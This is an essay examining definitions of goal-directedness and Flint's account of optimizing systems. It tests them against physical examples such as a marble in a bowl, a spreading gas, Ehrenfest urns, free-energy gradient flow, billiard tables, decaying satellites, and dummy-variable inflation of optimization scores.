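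Bedau uses "good for" to mean more than "helps to keep in existence". Water sustains both a plant and the vortex in a draining bath, but he counts it as good only for the plant, because the plant has interests, such as survival. A thing with interests can be better or worse off regardless of what anyone else thinks of it. Bedau admits that he would need a theory of value to explain why plants have interests and vortices don't.

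Bedau presents value as a necessary but not sufficient condition. Rain benefits crops without aiming at them, and a settling marble benefits anyone who finds it soothing to watch. His criterion therefore excludes a marble that benefits nobody, but it doesn't specify what else the soothing marble would need.

Bedau's account allows for goals that harm somebody. A torpedo that sinks a ship is good for those who fired it, or at least they think so, and Bedau says in a footnote that it can be enough for an appropriate person to have believed or intended the behaviour to be of value. The footnote also covers someone who takes a useless medicine in the hope of getting better.

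Pointless goals are harder for Bedau's criterion to handle. A man might go back to check a lock for the tenth time, knowing that the door is locked and wishing he could stop. If someone blocks the hallway, he goes round through the garden. His behaviour is plainly directed at checking the lock, but it benefits nobody, and he doesn't believe that it does. Tugby reports an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener that raises the same difficulty for machines, a weapon that turns out to pursue, plastically and persistently, targets its designers never intended. Its pursuit of those targets may be bad for everyone. Bedau could say that the designers meant the weapon as a whole to be valuable, but then the criterion depends on their hopes for the weapon rather than on its behaviour.

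The other worry is that value has no place in a physical definition. Bedau partly accepts this, concluding that a system's own causal dynamics don't determine whether it has a goal and conceding that his suggestion might mean abandoning naturalism. He defends the suggestion by saying that tying goals to value doesn't commit anyone to a particular theory of value. Biologists can also find out by investigation whether water makes a plant healthier.

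That is a fair reply, but it helps Flint very little. On Bedau's account, the potter's bowl and the river's hollow would still differ only because of the people around them. Examining the potter as well would help only if we already knew how to recognize interests in physical terms. If having interests means having natural goals, as some philosophers hold, the account is circular. Bedau thinks a circular account could still be informative, since many groups of concepts define one another, but it can't give a physical test to someone who doesn't already have one.

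### Later replies

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) agrees with Bedau that definitions based on behaviour have failed. He argues that none of them can at once exclude the marble, pick out a single goal for each process, and allow for goals that a system never reaches. For example, a salmon may swim towards the stream of its birth after the stream has dried up. The behaviour alone is consistent with too many possible goals.

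Of the two ways Okasha sees to keep goals as objective features of the world, the more promising is to require an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. Nothing in a marble represents the bottom of the bowl, so this condition would exclude it without appealing to value. The representation need not be conscious, but it is harder to find one in a growing organism. Okasha notes that it is controversial whether genes represent the adult form. If they don't, the condition might exclude Flint's tree as well as the marble.

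The alternative is that people project goals onto nature. Okasha cites psychological research suggesting that, from a young age, humans see purposes where there are none. On this view, a developing tadpole and a migrating swallow belong together only because both remind people of someone trying to achieve something. The marble would then be excluded mainly because it prompts this reaction less strongly. It isn't always excluded, as Stephen Wright's talk of what balls "seek" illustrates.

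A different response is to accept that simple, purely physical systems can be goal-directed, as Babcock and McShea (2023) openly do in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*. They hold that a goal-directed thing gets its direction from a field, meaning any larger physical structure that surrounds and guides it. A bacterium follows a chemical gradient, a homing torpedo follows the sound of a ship, and gravity directs any billiard ball above a pocket down into it. They treat plasticity and persistence as typical signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition.

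Their account also requires some freedom, but only in the sense that something other than the field can influence the movement. A bump from a neighbouring object is enough, so a marble that someone flicks on its way down has this freedom. The marble therefore seems to be goal-directed, though its goal is less clear. Babcock and McShea say that the gravity of a large body directs smaller bodies towards its centre. If gravity is the field, the marble's goal is the centre of the Earth and the bowl is an obstacle. The bottom of the bowl is the goal only if gravity and the bowl's surface together count as a single field. The choice of field thus determines the goal, as the choice of target set does in Flint's definition.

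The biologist Ernst Mayr tried to separate such cases from living things. He called processes "teleomatic" if they reach an end by following natural laws alone, such as a rock falling or hot iron cooling, and "teleonomic" if a built-in program controls them. Okasha reports Nagel's objection that the distinction, applied consistently, would also exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to count as teleonomic. Okasha himself doubts that the genome is much like a program, since the activity of genes depends heavily on their surroundings.

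Braithwaite and Nagel already allowed plasticity and persistence to come in degrees, so Tugby wonders why philosophers shouldn't accept the marble in the bowl as slightly goal-directed, and he leaves the decision to the reader. He thinks goals that a system never reaches are a more serious problem. In his example, which he takes from Israel Scheffler, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door and never gets out. One could say the dog would leave if the door opened, but if it were freezing outside, the dog might stay in even though it had wanted to leave.

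Tugby proposes that many goals depend on powers, which are properties directed towards an outcome whether or not it ever happens. Salt is soluble, and so directed towards dissolving, even if it never gets wet. Directedness in this sense occurs throughout simple physics, including in a ball's capacity to fall. But Tugby thinks that having a goal requires certain powers that belong to a complex, organized system. Anyone who excludes the ball on these grounds still has to say which kind of organization is enough, and Bedau's pendulums show how hard that is.

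### From goals to optimization

Bedau's rubber, balloon and magnetic pendulums, if they are damped, all settle from many starting points and recover from a push, so they are optimizing systems under Flint's definition. They are also counterexamples to any attempt to repair that definition by requiring more variables, more forces or a longer chain of causes.

It doesn't follow that the definition of optimization is wrong. A pendulum is a counterexample to a definition of goal-directedness because people are confident that pendulums have no goals. They are much less confident that pendulums don't optimize anything, and physicists and engineers often use the word for such systems. Bedau's argument depends on a shared judgement about the pendulum, and there is no shared judgement about whether it optimizes.

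Nagel's complaint that the concept is superfluous is stronger, because it depends on how much the term covers rather than on what people associate with it. But it is less damaging to Flint, whose definition excludes the bottle cap, the satellite and the frictionless pendulum, and so draws a distinction, though not the one Nagel wanted. A concept can also be useful even if it applies very widely, as "attractor" is in mathematics. The complaint is strongest against someone who wants "optimization" to pick out unusual or impressive systems.

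Requiring the outcome to be valuable works badly as a condition for optimization. If a programmer mistypes a function and leaves the computer to minimize it, the program still finds the minimum, even if the result is useless to everybody. Similarly, it is awkward to call 26 °C the faulty thermostat's goal, but the room still tends towards 26 °C, which is all that a target set requires.

An agent can also have a goal without forming an optimizing system, in Flint's sense, with its surroundings. The dog in the cave has a goal, but as long as the door stays shut, the dog and the cave don't tend towards any configuration in which the dog is outside. Although a marble in a bowl is an optimizing system, the dog and the cave are not one when those configurations are the target set.

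## A gas spreading through a box

The ball and the pendulum settle because they lose energy to the air and to whatever they touch. A gas in an isolated box can't lose energy to anything, yet it also settles. Suppose a partition divides the box in two, with gas in the left half and nothing in the right. When someone removes the partition, the gas quickly fills the whole box and stays spread out.

Pinochet and Sonnino (2026), in *Gravity, Entropy, and the Second Law*, give the resulting change in entropy as

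ΔS = N k_B ln(V/V₀)

where N is the number of molecules, V₀ the volume before and V the volume after. If the volume doubles, the change is exactly one bit per molecule, because each molecule can now be in either half. The temperature of an ideal gas, whose molecules exert no forces on each other at a distance, stays the same.

A million molecules therefore gain a million bits of entropy. This number measures how much the gas's range of possible arrangements has grown, whereas the ball's 43 bits measured how much its range of possible states had shrunk. To call the gas an optimizer, one would have to find some property of it whose range shrinks.

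### The Ehrenfest urns

The obvious candidate is the number of molecules in the left half. Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest devised a simple model of how this number changes. In their model, N numbered particles sit in two urns, which stand for the two halves of the box, and at each step a randomly chosen particle moves to the other urn. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) treats the number of particles in one urn as the macrostate and the list of which urn each particle is in as the microstate.

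If n particles are on the left, the next one to move comes from the left with probability n/N. The expected change in n is therefore 1 − 2n/N. Writing d for the excess over an even split, n − N/2, this means that the expected excess shrinks by the same factor at every step:

expected d after t moves = starting d × (1 − 2/N)^t

With 100 particles, all on the left at the start, d begins at 50 and the factor is 0.98. The expected excess falls to about 6.6 after 100 moves and 0.9 after 200. Since n normally fluctuates by about 5 (half the square root of N), the excess after 100 moves is hard to distinguish from noise in a single run. If someone later moves 20 extra particles to the left, the expected excess falls to about 7 after 50 more moves.

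The number of particles on the left behaves rather like the heavily damped ball, drifting towards the middle at a rate proportional to its distance from it. But nothing pulls the particles towards an even split. When 70 of the 100 are on the left, the next one to move comes from the left 70% of the time only because more of them are there.

According to *The role of the number of degrees of freedom and chaos* (2015), the excess decays with a time constant of −1/ln(1 − 2/N), or roughly N/2 moves. *Irreversibility and typicality* (2019) proves that for large N, each run stays very close to the average at all times. With a million particles, the split comes within 1% of even after about 2.3 million moves, and the normal fluctuation is then only about 500 particles.

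The microstate doesn't converge. Any move can be undone at the next step with the same probability, and in the long run all 2^N arrangements are equally common. The mathematician Mark Kac proved that the average time before every particle is back in the first urn is 2^N moves. That is eight moves for three particles but about 10³⁰ for 100 particles, which would take roughly three million times the age of the universe at a million moves per second.

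### How large the target set is

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint concludes that the universe as a whole is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one. The universe is heading towards maximum entropy, but this apparent target set takes up almost the entire basin. Only a minute fraction of the possible configurations of matter and energy contain stars and galaxies, so a configuration picked at random would almost certainly be a nearly uniform gas already.

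A reader of the essay replied that the answer depends on what one counts. If one counts macrostates, the target is tiny, perhaps a single state in which a very thin bath of particles has the same temperature everywhere. The universe is then an extremely powerful but very slow optimizer. The reader thought counting macrostates was almost always better, because people care about them and naturally use them to describe systems.

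A box of a million molecules shows how much the two counts differ. The macrostate is the number of molecules in each half, as in *Boltzmann's entropy during free expansion of an interacting ideal gas* (2022), and the target is a split within 1% of even, with between 495,000 and 505,000 molecules on the left. As with the ball, the narrowing in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the basin's size to the target's size.

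If we count microstates, the basin is all 2^1,000,000 ways of assigning the molecules to the two halves of the box. The number of molecules in the left half has a standard deviation of 500, so the edges of the target are ten standard deviations from the mean. Only a fraction of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ of the arrangements lie outside the target, so going from the basin to the target narrows the possibilities by about 2 × 10⁻²³ bits.

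Counting by macrostates gives a quite different result. If the possible numbers of molecules on the left, from zero to a million, are divided into 101 equal bands of density, the middle band almost exactly matches the target. If every band counts equally, reaching the middle one narrows the possibilities by log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits.

The reader went further than Flint on the first count and argued that the target should then be the whole basin, not just nearly all of it. A microstate with every molecule on the left is as likely as any other single microstate. The gas soon leaves the set of such states, but it would leave any other small set just as soon, such as a list of arrangements drawn at random. On this view, no special force drives the gas out of the left half, and there's no reason to exclude those microstates from the target.

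The second count is partly arbitrary, because somebody has to choose the bands and weight them equally. With 1,001 bands, the score rises to about 10 bits. But the middle band is then so narrow that the gas is inside it only about two thirds of the time, so it can hardly serve as a target that the gas reliably reaches. Fluctuations therefore limit how fine the bands can be. The equal weights are harder to justify. One practical reason for them is that a person with a pump and a valve can start the gas with 60% or 90% of its molecules on the left, and has no reason to start with a random microstate. That supports treating all these densities as possible starting points, but it doesn't show that they should count equally.

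Using the microstate count only for the gas is also a problem. If the ball, its bowl and the surrounding air are in an isolated chamber, the entropy of the surroundings rises by about 3 × 10¹⁸ bits when the ball settles. Microstates with the ball at the bottom therefore outnumber those with the ball still at the rim by a factor of roughly 2 to the power of 3 × 10¹⁸. Since nearly every microstate of the chamber has the ball at the bottom, Flint's argument about the universe implies that the ball isn't an optimizing system either.

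Flint avoids this result because he describes the ball's basin macroscopically, as the places in the valley where it might start, but counts every possible configuration of matter and energy for the universe. If both cases are treated the same way, either both the gas and the ball count as optimizers or neither does, at least judging by the size of the target. This supports the reader's reply, but it doesn't make the gas a powerful optimizer, because a score of 6.7 bits is modest and describes a single number.

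Flint's uniform gas is also a doubtful picture of the universe's final state. Pinochet and Sonnino explain that uniformity is no longer a sign of high entropy once a gas is massive enough for its own gravity to matter. A slightly denser patch attracts more matter and grows. As the cloud slowly contracts, about half of the gravitational energy it releases speeds up its molecules, and the cloud can radiate the rest. For the second law to hold, the radiation must gain more entropy than the shrinking cloud loses. They calculate that a black hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of about 10⁵⁴ joules per kelvin. Flint's argument requires only that the states of maximum entropy be the great majority, whatever they look like, but the small box is a clearer case.

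### Why an isolated gas has no attractor

Flint's optimizing systems closely resemble systems with attractors, but an isolated gas described by its microstates has no attractor. This is because of Liouville's theorem, a result in classical mechanics about volumes in phase space.

A microstate of a million molecules is a point in a phase space with six million coordinates, three for each molecule's position and three for its momentum. If a set of possible starting microstates fills some volume of this space, then by Liouville's theorem that volume stays the same as the microstates evolve. The ball's phase-space area shrank only because friction passed its energy to molecules that the description left out, whereas the description of the gas includes every molecule.

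If every microstate in some region ended up inside a smaller part of that region, the volume they occupy would have shrunk, which contradicts the theorem. So no region of starting points can converge on a smaller target within itself.

The gas can still spread, because in almost all of phase space the gas is already spread out. *Entropy growth during free expansion of an ideal gas* (Chakraborti, Dhar and colleagues, 2021) puts the equilibrium macrostate's share of phase space at about 1 − e^(−cN) for a gas of N molecules, where c is a positive constant. The microstates with every molecule on the left easily fit into this region. As they enter it, an equal volume of other microstates leaves. Reversing the velocity of every molecule in a gas that had just spread would produce one of the microstates that leave, and the gas would gather in the left half again.

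The cloud keeps its volume as it stretches into ever thinner threads that run through all the available space, so nearly every cell of a coarse grid contains some of it. To see how the choice of grid matters, Chakraborti and colleagues simulated ten million particles released from the left half of a one-dimensional box. The particles passed through each other and bounced only off the walls. When the team defined macrostates by the density, momentum and energy in small stretches of the box, the entropy rose steadily by ln 2 per particle, the expected amount. When they sorted the particles into cells by position and velocity, the entropy rose by the same total but more slowly for narrower velocity cells, taking twice as long when the cell width was halved. In the limit of infinitely fine cells, the entropy would not rise at all in any fixed time, as Liouville's theorem implies.

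The team also found a starting state from which the gas never settles. They gave alternate particles equal and opposite velocities, so every particle returned to its starting position and velocity after the same interval, and the entropy went up and down indefinitely. When they changed each velocity by a random amount of up to 10%, the entropy again rose by ln 2 per particle and levelled off.

In Flint's definition, a disturbance is something the system has to overcome on its way to the target, but here a disturbance allowed the gas to get there. Because the gas needed that disturbance, the basin also has holes, which are starting points that don't lead to equilibrium on their own. They take up a negligible share of the volume, but nobody can describe them in terms of density or pressure. The gas therefore fails a definition that requires convergence from every point in the basin, but may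 meet one that requires it from nearly every point.

Even a gas that reaches equilibrium doesn't stay there permanently. Henri Poincaré's recurrence theorem applies to isolated systems whose available phase space has a finite volume, such as a gas with a fixed energy in a box. As a small region of starting microstates evolves, its images at regular intervals all have the same volume. If none of them overlapped, their total volume would eventually exceed the space available, so at least two must overlap. Tracing the overlap back in time shows that some microstates in the original region return to it. A slightly longer argument shows that almost all of them do.

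In 1896, Ernst Zermelo used the theorem to argue that entropy can't always increase, since the gas must eventually return to the left half. Ludwig Boltzmann answered that this would take about 10^(10^19) seconds for a cubic centimetre of air. *Irreversibility and typicality* calls the objection harmless for large systems because nobody could observe such a return. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) replies that this misses the point, because Zermelo's objection was about whether the law is strictly true, and a return would violate the law even if nobody ever saw it.

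Boltzmann's answer is good enough for Flint's definition, which requires only a tendency. In another context, Flint suggests that one could set a time limit and ask whether the system tends towards its target until then. If the definition required true attractors, it would exclude every isolated system described by its microstates, not only the gas. It would also exclude Flint's construction crew, which works in a sealed chamber, because Liouville's theorem applies to the atoms of the crew, the bricks and the air in the same way.

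### Spreading is not the second law

The reader who discussed the two counts also suggested that the second law of thermodynamics might be the true optimizer, since it seems to drive every isolated system towards higher entropy. This suggestion conflates two principles that philosophers of physics now distinguish.

Brown and Uffink, in *The Origins of Time-Asymmetry in Thermodynamics*, gave the name "minus first law" to the principle that an isolated system in a fixed, finite volume will spontaneously reach a unique state of equilibrium, whatever state it starts in. The other laws of thermodynamics presuppose this principle. The second law, as Robertson (2020) explains in *In Search of the Holy Grail*, is instead about interventions on a system already in equilibrium. Certain interventions make the system's initial state irrecoverable, meaning that nobody can restore it without leaving some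 change in the surroundings.

The gas starts in equilibrium in the left half of the box and would stay there forever if left alone. Removing the partition is an intervention. The minus first law covers the spreading that follows, and the second law relates the equilibrium states before and after. Someone can push the gas back with a piston, but for a mole of gas at 300 K this takes at least 1.7 kilojoules of work, which end up as heat in the surroundings.

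Whether the gas's entropy rises depends on how the gas expands. If thermally insulated gas pushes a piston outwards very slowly and without friction, it does work and cools, but its entropy stays the same and the process can be reversed. Robertson therefore describes thermodynamic entropy as a quantity that, for a thermally isolated system, stays constant in very slow changes and rises in others. This entropy isn't defined while the gas is rushing into the empty half of the box. Thermodynamics has no equations of motion and no explicit time variable, so the second law can't describe a path towards a target.

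The minus first law, by contrast, comes very close to Flint's definition. "Whatever state it starts in" describes a basin, and the unique equilibrium is a target set. *Time and irreversibility in axiomatic thermodynamics*, by Marsland, Brown and Valente, likewise traces the direction of time in thermodynamics to this principle and not to the second law. So if isolated systems in general count as optimizing, they do so because they equilibrate.

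But the minus first law is an idealization, and Robertson gives two reasons why equilibrium may not last. One is recurrence, and the other is that a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen at room temperature appears to be in equilibrium until somebody strikes a match. The mixture returns to an even density after someone stirs it, but a spark turns it into water. Whether it is robust therefore depends on the perturbation, as with the ball that someone reshapes into a cube.

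An isolated gas also doesn't return to its original temperature after someone briefly heats the box. It spreads evenly again but stays warmer, because the extra energy can't leave. The gas therefore returns to the target after this disturbance if the target is an even density, but not if the target also includes a temperature of 300 K.

### The ball and the gas in contact with a heat bath

The gas can recover its temperature if the box touches a heat bath, surroundings so large that they stay at a fixed temperature T whatever heat they absorb. In this situation, the quantity that reaches an extreme value is neither energy nor entropy alone. If the system's energy changes by ΔU at fixed volume, the bath loses that much heat, and its entropy changes by −ΔU/T. The system and the bath together are isolated, so their total entropy can't fall:

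ΔS − ΔU/T ≥ 0, and therefore ΔU − TΔS ≤ 0

The left side of the last inequality is the change in free energy, F = U − TS. A system in contact with a heat bath can lower its free energy by giving up energy or gaining entropy.

The 10 g ball's free energy falls because the ball loses 0.01 joules of energy as it settles. Its range of possible positions and velocities also narrows, which lowers its entropy by up to 61 bits, but at 300 K this offsets the fall in free energy by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The gas has the same energy after it spreads, so its free energy falls only because its entropy rises. A million molecules gain a million bits of entropy, which lowers the free energy by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

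The same rule makes heavy particles settle at the bottom and light ones spread out, with a continuous range between these two cases. At a given temperature, the chance of finding a particle of mass m at height z is exp(−mgz/k_BT) times the chance of finding it at the bottom. In a bowl with a radius of curvature of 20 cm, this spreads the 10 g ball over about a tenth of a nanometre. A speck as heavy as a virus, about 10⁻¹⁸ kg, would wander about 9 mm either side of the centre (ignoring buoyancy and sticking). A nitrogen molecule is so light that it could be anywhere in the bowl with nearly equal probability.

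Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1999), in *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation*, proved something stronger about how such particles get there. Their equation describes a heavily damped particle that slides down a potential Ψ while molecules knock it about at random:

∂ρ/∂t = div(ρ∇Ψ) + β⁻¹Δρ

Here ρ is the probability density of the particle's position and β is proportional to the inverse of the temperature. The first term on the right carries probability downhill, and the second spreads it out. For a large number of independent particles, ρ is also the density of the cloud they form. The free energy of a density is

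F(ρ) = ∫Ψρ dx + β⁻¹ ∫ρ log ρ dx

where the first integral is the average energy and the second is the entropy with its sign reversed. Physicists already knew that F can only fall as ρ evolves. Jordan and colleagues proved that it falls by the steepest route.

"Steepest" means the largest drop for a given distance, so it requires a way to measure how far apart two densities are. They used the Wasserstein distance, which treats each density as a pile of material. Any way of rearranging one pile into the other has a total, found by multiplying the mass of each bit of material by the square of the distance it moves and adding up the results. The Wasserstein distance is the square root of the smallest possible total. For example, shifting an entire cloud by 10 cm without changing its shape is a distance of 10 cm.

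They then built the motion out of small steps of duration h. At each step, the new density is the one that minimizes

½ (distance from the old density)² + h F(new density)

The first term penalizes moving far, and the second rewards a low free energy. As h shrinks to zero, the steps converge to the solution of the diffusion equation above. If the temperature is zero and all the probability sits at one point, the distance is the ordinary distance between points and F is the potential. The steps then trace the path of the heavily damped ball, which is ordinary gradient descent. When Ψ is constant, only the entropy term remains, and the cloud spreads by steepest ascent in entropy.

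The result describes the gas in the box imperfectly. Molecules released into a vacuum fly freely at first instead of diffusing, so the result applies better to a drop of scent spreading through still air. The original proof is also for unbounded space. In *Variational structures for the Fokker–Planck equation with general Dirichlet boundary conditions*, Quattrocchi (2026) modifies the stepwise construction to cover regions with a fixed density at their boundary. In one dimension, Quattrocchi also proves that the motion is a gradient flow under a modified Wasserstein distance.

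Within these limits, diffusion literally performs gradient descent. Anyone who counts gradient descent as optimization because of the path it follows has to count diffusion too, for the same reason they have to count the ball. Contact with the bath also removes the difficulty with attractors. If the potential rises steeply enough, there is a single stationary density, which can be a true attractor because the equation represents the bath only as random knocks and leaves out what happens to the bath's own molecules.

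The proof leaves open whether free energy is the objective in any sense beyond the mathematics. Jordan and colleagues point out that the plain diffusion equation, with no potential, was already known to be steepest descent on a different quantity, ½∫|∇ρ|² dx, which measures how uneven the density is. That description also uses a different distance, which compares densities point by point. The motion is the same in both cases, so someone who watched the cloud spread could not tell whether it was maximizing entropy or minimizing unevenness.

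Thermodynamics gives a reason to prefer free energy, since it falls because the combined entropy of the system and the bath rises. But this doesn't show that the cloud spreads in order to lower its free energy, and the same is true of the ball and its height.

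## How the description changes the verdict on a metal bar, a billiard table and a satellite

Heat spreads along a metal bar by the same equation as scent through still air. If T is the temperature at distance x from one end at time t, then

∂T/∂t = D ∂²T/∂x²

where D, the thermal diffusivity, measures how quickly the material evens out differences in temperature. The right side is negative where the temperature profile has a hump and positive where it has a dip, so the humps sink and the dips fill.

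In an insulated bar of length L, any starting temperature profile is the average temperature plus a sum of cosine waves, with one, two, three or more half-wavelengths fitting along the bar. The wave with n half-wavelengths shrinks in proportion to exp(−n²t/τ), where τ = L²/(π²D), so fine unevenness disappears first. For copper, D is about 1.15 × 10⁻⁴ m² per second, so τ is about 9 seconds for a 10 cm bar and a hundred times as long for a one-metre bar.

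Suppose half of the short bar starts at 80 °C and the other half at 20 °C. The ends differ by about 28 °C after 9 seconds and by about 0.1 °C after a minute. If someone then briefly holds a flame to one end, the bar evens out again, but at a higher temperature. The target set therefore has to include every uniform temperature, not just 50 °C.

### The charge of triviality

The reader who distinguished the two ways of counting a gas's states also asked Flint whether a metal bar is an optimizer. The bar has a clear target set (the states of uniform temperature) and a much larger basin (every temperature distribution that doesn't vaporize it). Since nothing about the bar is special, the reader concluded that virtually any isolated system trivially optimizes for higher entropy.

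The reader complained more broadly that the definition doesn't specify which features of a system matter, and nearly every object has some feature that settles. Even the bottle cap, Flint's example of something that isn't an optimizing system, springs back into shape after someone squeezes it. It therefore counts as an optimizing system if the target is its own shape, but not if the target is "the water is in the bottle".

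The reader was thinking of computer programs as well as metal. During training, the average size of a neural network's weights might settle at a steady value and return there after a disturbance. More complicated quantities might do the same, and some could look like sub-goals that nobody wanted the network to have. The definition treats all these quantities alike, so it doesn't help anyone decide which to worry about.

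Another commenter extended the list. A leaf in the sun turns yellow from almost any starting state, a knife that nobody sharpens gets duller, and a program that shows a welcome message only once ends up not showing it. In general, the commenter argued, if old things differ from young things of the same kind, one can say that they optimize for whatever comes with age. The commenter also mentioned a spaceship leaving Earth, but that example doesn't work, because a coasting spaceship comes back if someone turns it around. The knife is a better example, because it gets dull again after someone sharpens it, provided that the system includes a person who keeps cutting with it.

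The commenter also mentioned a hot rock cooling in air. Flint replied that this is only entropy increasing. If someone assigned every particle a random temperature, the averages for the rock and the air would almost certainly be nearly equal, so the target takes up most of the configuration space. The same argument would exclude the metal bar, but it depends on counting microstates, and by that count the settling ball doesn't qualify as optimization either.

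### Where the billiard balls stop

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint says that balls bouncing around a billiard table are not an optimizing system, because if someone moves one of them, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement.

When one billiard ball hits another nearly head-on, the second moves off along the line between their centres. Shifting the first ball sideways by a small distance δ turns this line by an angle of about δ divided by the width of a ball. If the balls are 5.7 cm wide and travel 50 cm between collisions, each collision multiplies the shift by nearly nine. After a chain of five collisions, a shift of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to about 5 cm, so no particular arrangement of the balls can serve as the target.

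The commenter who listed the leaf and the knife proposed a different target, the set of all states in which every ball is stationary. Flint agreed that the table is an optimizing system in that sense, just as a ball rolling down a hill is. This contradicts the essay, which says that a billiard table is not robust along any dimension. Flint's reply is correct, because fifteen balls rolling on a flat table have thirty position coordinates and thirty velocity coordinates, and friction brings all the velocities to zero whatever the positions are, even after someone pushes a ball.

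Flint added that he wanted to avoid separating an agent from the thing it optimizes. That explains why he doesn't mind calling the whole table an optimizing system, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the definition is too broad. Another commenter pointed out that entropy increases in both the table and the ball-on-the-hill examples if one considers the full system. By the reasoning Flint had just applied to the hot rock, neither should count.

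A different critic, whose comments a reader passed on to Flint, argued that a billiard table is an optimizing system with "all balls in pockets" as its target. On a frictionless table with perfectly elastic collisions, the balls would keep bouncing until they fell into pockets, though a few might repeat a path that misses every pocket. The critic suggested having a robot nudge those balls. Friction counts as a perturbation on this view, and it may stop some balls before they reach a pocket. The critic said this doesn't matter because Flint's definition requires the system only to tend towards its target.

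Friction often stops a ball before it falls into a pocket. Suppose a table measures 2.5 by 1.25 metres and has six pockets, each with an opening about 6 cm wider than a ball. If collisions keep mixing up the balls' directions, a ball travels about 27 metres on average before it falls in. A ball that starts at 2 metres per second, with a rolling resistance of a hundredth of its weight, stops after about 20 metres even if it loses no energy at the cushions.

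A ball that has stopped in the middle of the table no longer tends towards a pocket in any ordinary sense, and it would stay where it is even on a frictionless table. It is therefore outside the basin, so Kosoy's argument about perturbations inside the basin doesn't help the critic. Friction pushes the system out of its basin, which means the real table isn't robust to friction.

Another reader had noticed that Flint never defines "evolve towards". Either the system must reach the target, or there must be a way to measure whether it is getting closer. The reader added that such a measure would rank all configurations, so it might make a separate target set unnecessary. In any case, a stationary ball doesn't get closer to a pocket.

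In describing a frictionless table, the critic treats friction on the cloth as an outside disturbance but still relies on friction in the pockets. A ball that drops 10 cm into a pocket gains enough speed to climb back out, so it stays in only if the pocket dissipates energy.

### A satellite and the boundary of the system

The critic's next example, the satellite, is stronger. Flint excluded it because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a nudge. The critic instead chose the target "a scorched pile of junk on the surface of the Earth", which a satellite in low orbit tends towards because of air resistance.

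The mechanism resembles the ball's. A satellite of mass m in a circular orbit of radius r has energy

E = −GMm/(2r)

where G is the gravitational constant and M the mass of the Earth. Drag steadily lowers E, so r must shrink. (The satellite speeds up as it descends, from about 7.67 km per second at a height of 400 km to 7.79 at 200 km, because falling adds more kinetic energy than drag removes.) A small nudge changes the orbit but not the outcome. At 400 km, it takes an extra 3.2 km per second or so to send the satellite away from Earth for good, and this is one edge of the basin.

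Many satellites carry rockets that correct their orbits. The critic pointed out that if the system includes these rockets, it is an optimizing system with the chosen orbit as its target, and drag is a perturbation. If the target is instead wreckage on the ground, drag is part of the system and the rockets are the perturbation. The satellite moves the same way under both descriptions.

Flint's insistence on complete systems removes much of the freedom to change the verdict by redrawing the boundary. Suppose the system includes the Earth, its atmosphere, the satellite, the rockets and five years' supply of fuel. The system then shows both tendencies at different times, without anything being moved across the boundary. For the first few years the satellite returns to its orbit after each small disturbance, and once the fuel runs out it comes down.

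The remaining choice is the time limit, which Flint suggested because every power source eventually runs out. The limit matters even for satellites without rockets. One at 400 km usually comes down within a few years, while one at 800 km can stay up for centuries, so with a limit of fifty years, only the first is in the basin for wreckage. *Defining optimization* similarly suggests that optimization can be a temporary property of a system's path, because many physical systems eventually spread out over all the states available to them, but people plainly see optimization in them before that happens.

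The critic showed that the choice of basin can change the verdict too. Suppose a bottle in a sealed room has a cap that lets water molecules in but not out, so that all the water vapour in the room eventually ends up in the bottle. If the basin includes only states with the water already inside, the bottle fails Flint's definition, but if it also includes states with water elsewhere in the room, the bottle passes. The critic proposed that every description should start with a basin larger than the target, and that the system's behaviour should then decide the verdict. This works well here, since a bottle with an ordinary cap doesn't draw in water from outside and so still fails.

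A one-way cap that moved vapour from a 30 m³ room into a one-litre bottle would lower the vapour's entropy by about 15 bits per molecule, and it would have to put that entropy somewhere else. Daniel C explains why with the example of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a small door. Because the laws of physics are reversible, the demon's memory has to keep a record of where each molecule came from. A complete description of the system with the cap would likewise include the place where the entropy went.

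### Variables that add nothing but size

People who agree on the target may still disagree about whether it is smaller than the basin. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* objects that "smaller" makes little sense when there are infinitely many configurations. For example, a square-root program might start from any positive number and finish in a short interval around the answer. The program seems to have done some optimizing, yet the interval contains as many points as the whole set of positive numbers, because each point in one can be paired with exactly one point in the other.

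Measuring length instead of counting points solves this case, but length depends on the choice of variable. Let d be the temperature difference between the two ends of the copper bar, which can be up to 60 °C, and let the target be d < 0.1 °C. Measured in degrees, the target is a six-hundredth of the basin, or about 9 bits of narrowing. If the same cooling is measured by the logarithm of d, the target is infinitely long, because the logarithm falls without limit as d approaches zero, while the rest of the basin has a finite length.

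One of Flint's readers showed how to exploit this freedom. Take any system and add k binary variables that have nothing to do with the rest of it, together with a rule that resets them all to zero at every step. The basin now includes every combination of their values, so it is 2^k times as large. The target set, in which they are all zero, stays the same size. The score in bits therefore rises by k:

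log₂(2^k × basin / target) = log₂(basin / target) + k

A thousand such dummy variables therefore add a thousand bits, and even one can change the verdict. A capped bottle of water does not count as optimization because its basin and target are the same, but adding one dummy variable makes the basin twice as large as the target. If someone sets the variable to one, the system resets it, so the "tendency" is perfectly robust.

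The reader gave a less artificial example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. If the variable is a 64-bit number, it has 2⁶⁴ possible values and one target, which gives a score of 64 bits. Flint's program for finding the square root of two scores slightly lower, about 62 bits, if it stores its guess in the same format, because only about a quarter of the possible values lead to √2.

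Flint could reply that configurations must be physical, so nobody can add a variable just by writing it down. This excludes imaginary variables, but not real ones that behave the same way. For example, a computer can have a thousand memory cells that it clears at every step. A natural example is the velocity of the ball in very thick fluid, which accounted for nearly all of the ball's 87,000 bits.

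### Choosing the description on principle

The reader who raised the problem of dummy variables suggested choosing the configuration space by Occam's razor, which favours the simplest description that does the job. This would remove variables that have no effect on anything else. The reader also hoped that different observers' scores would then agree to within a constant, as they do for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Switching programming languages changes that length by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The reader admitted that a similar guarantee for optimization might be impossible.

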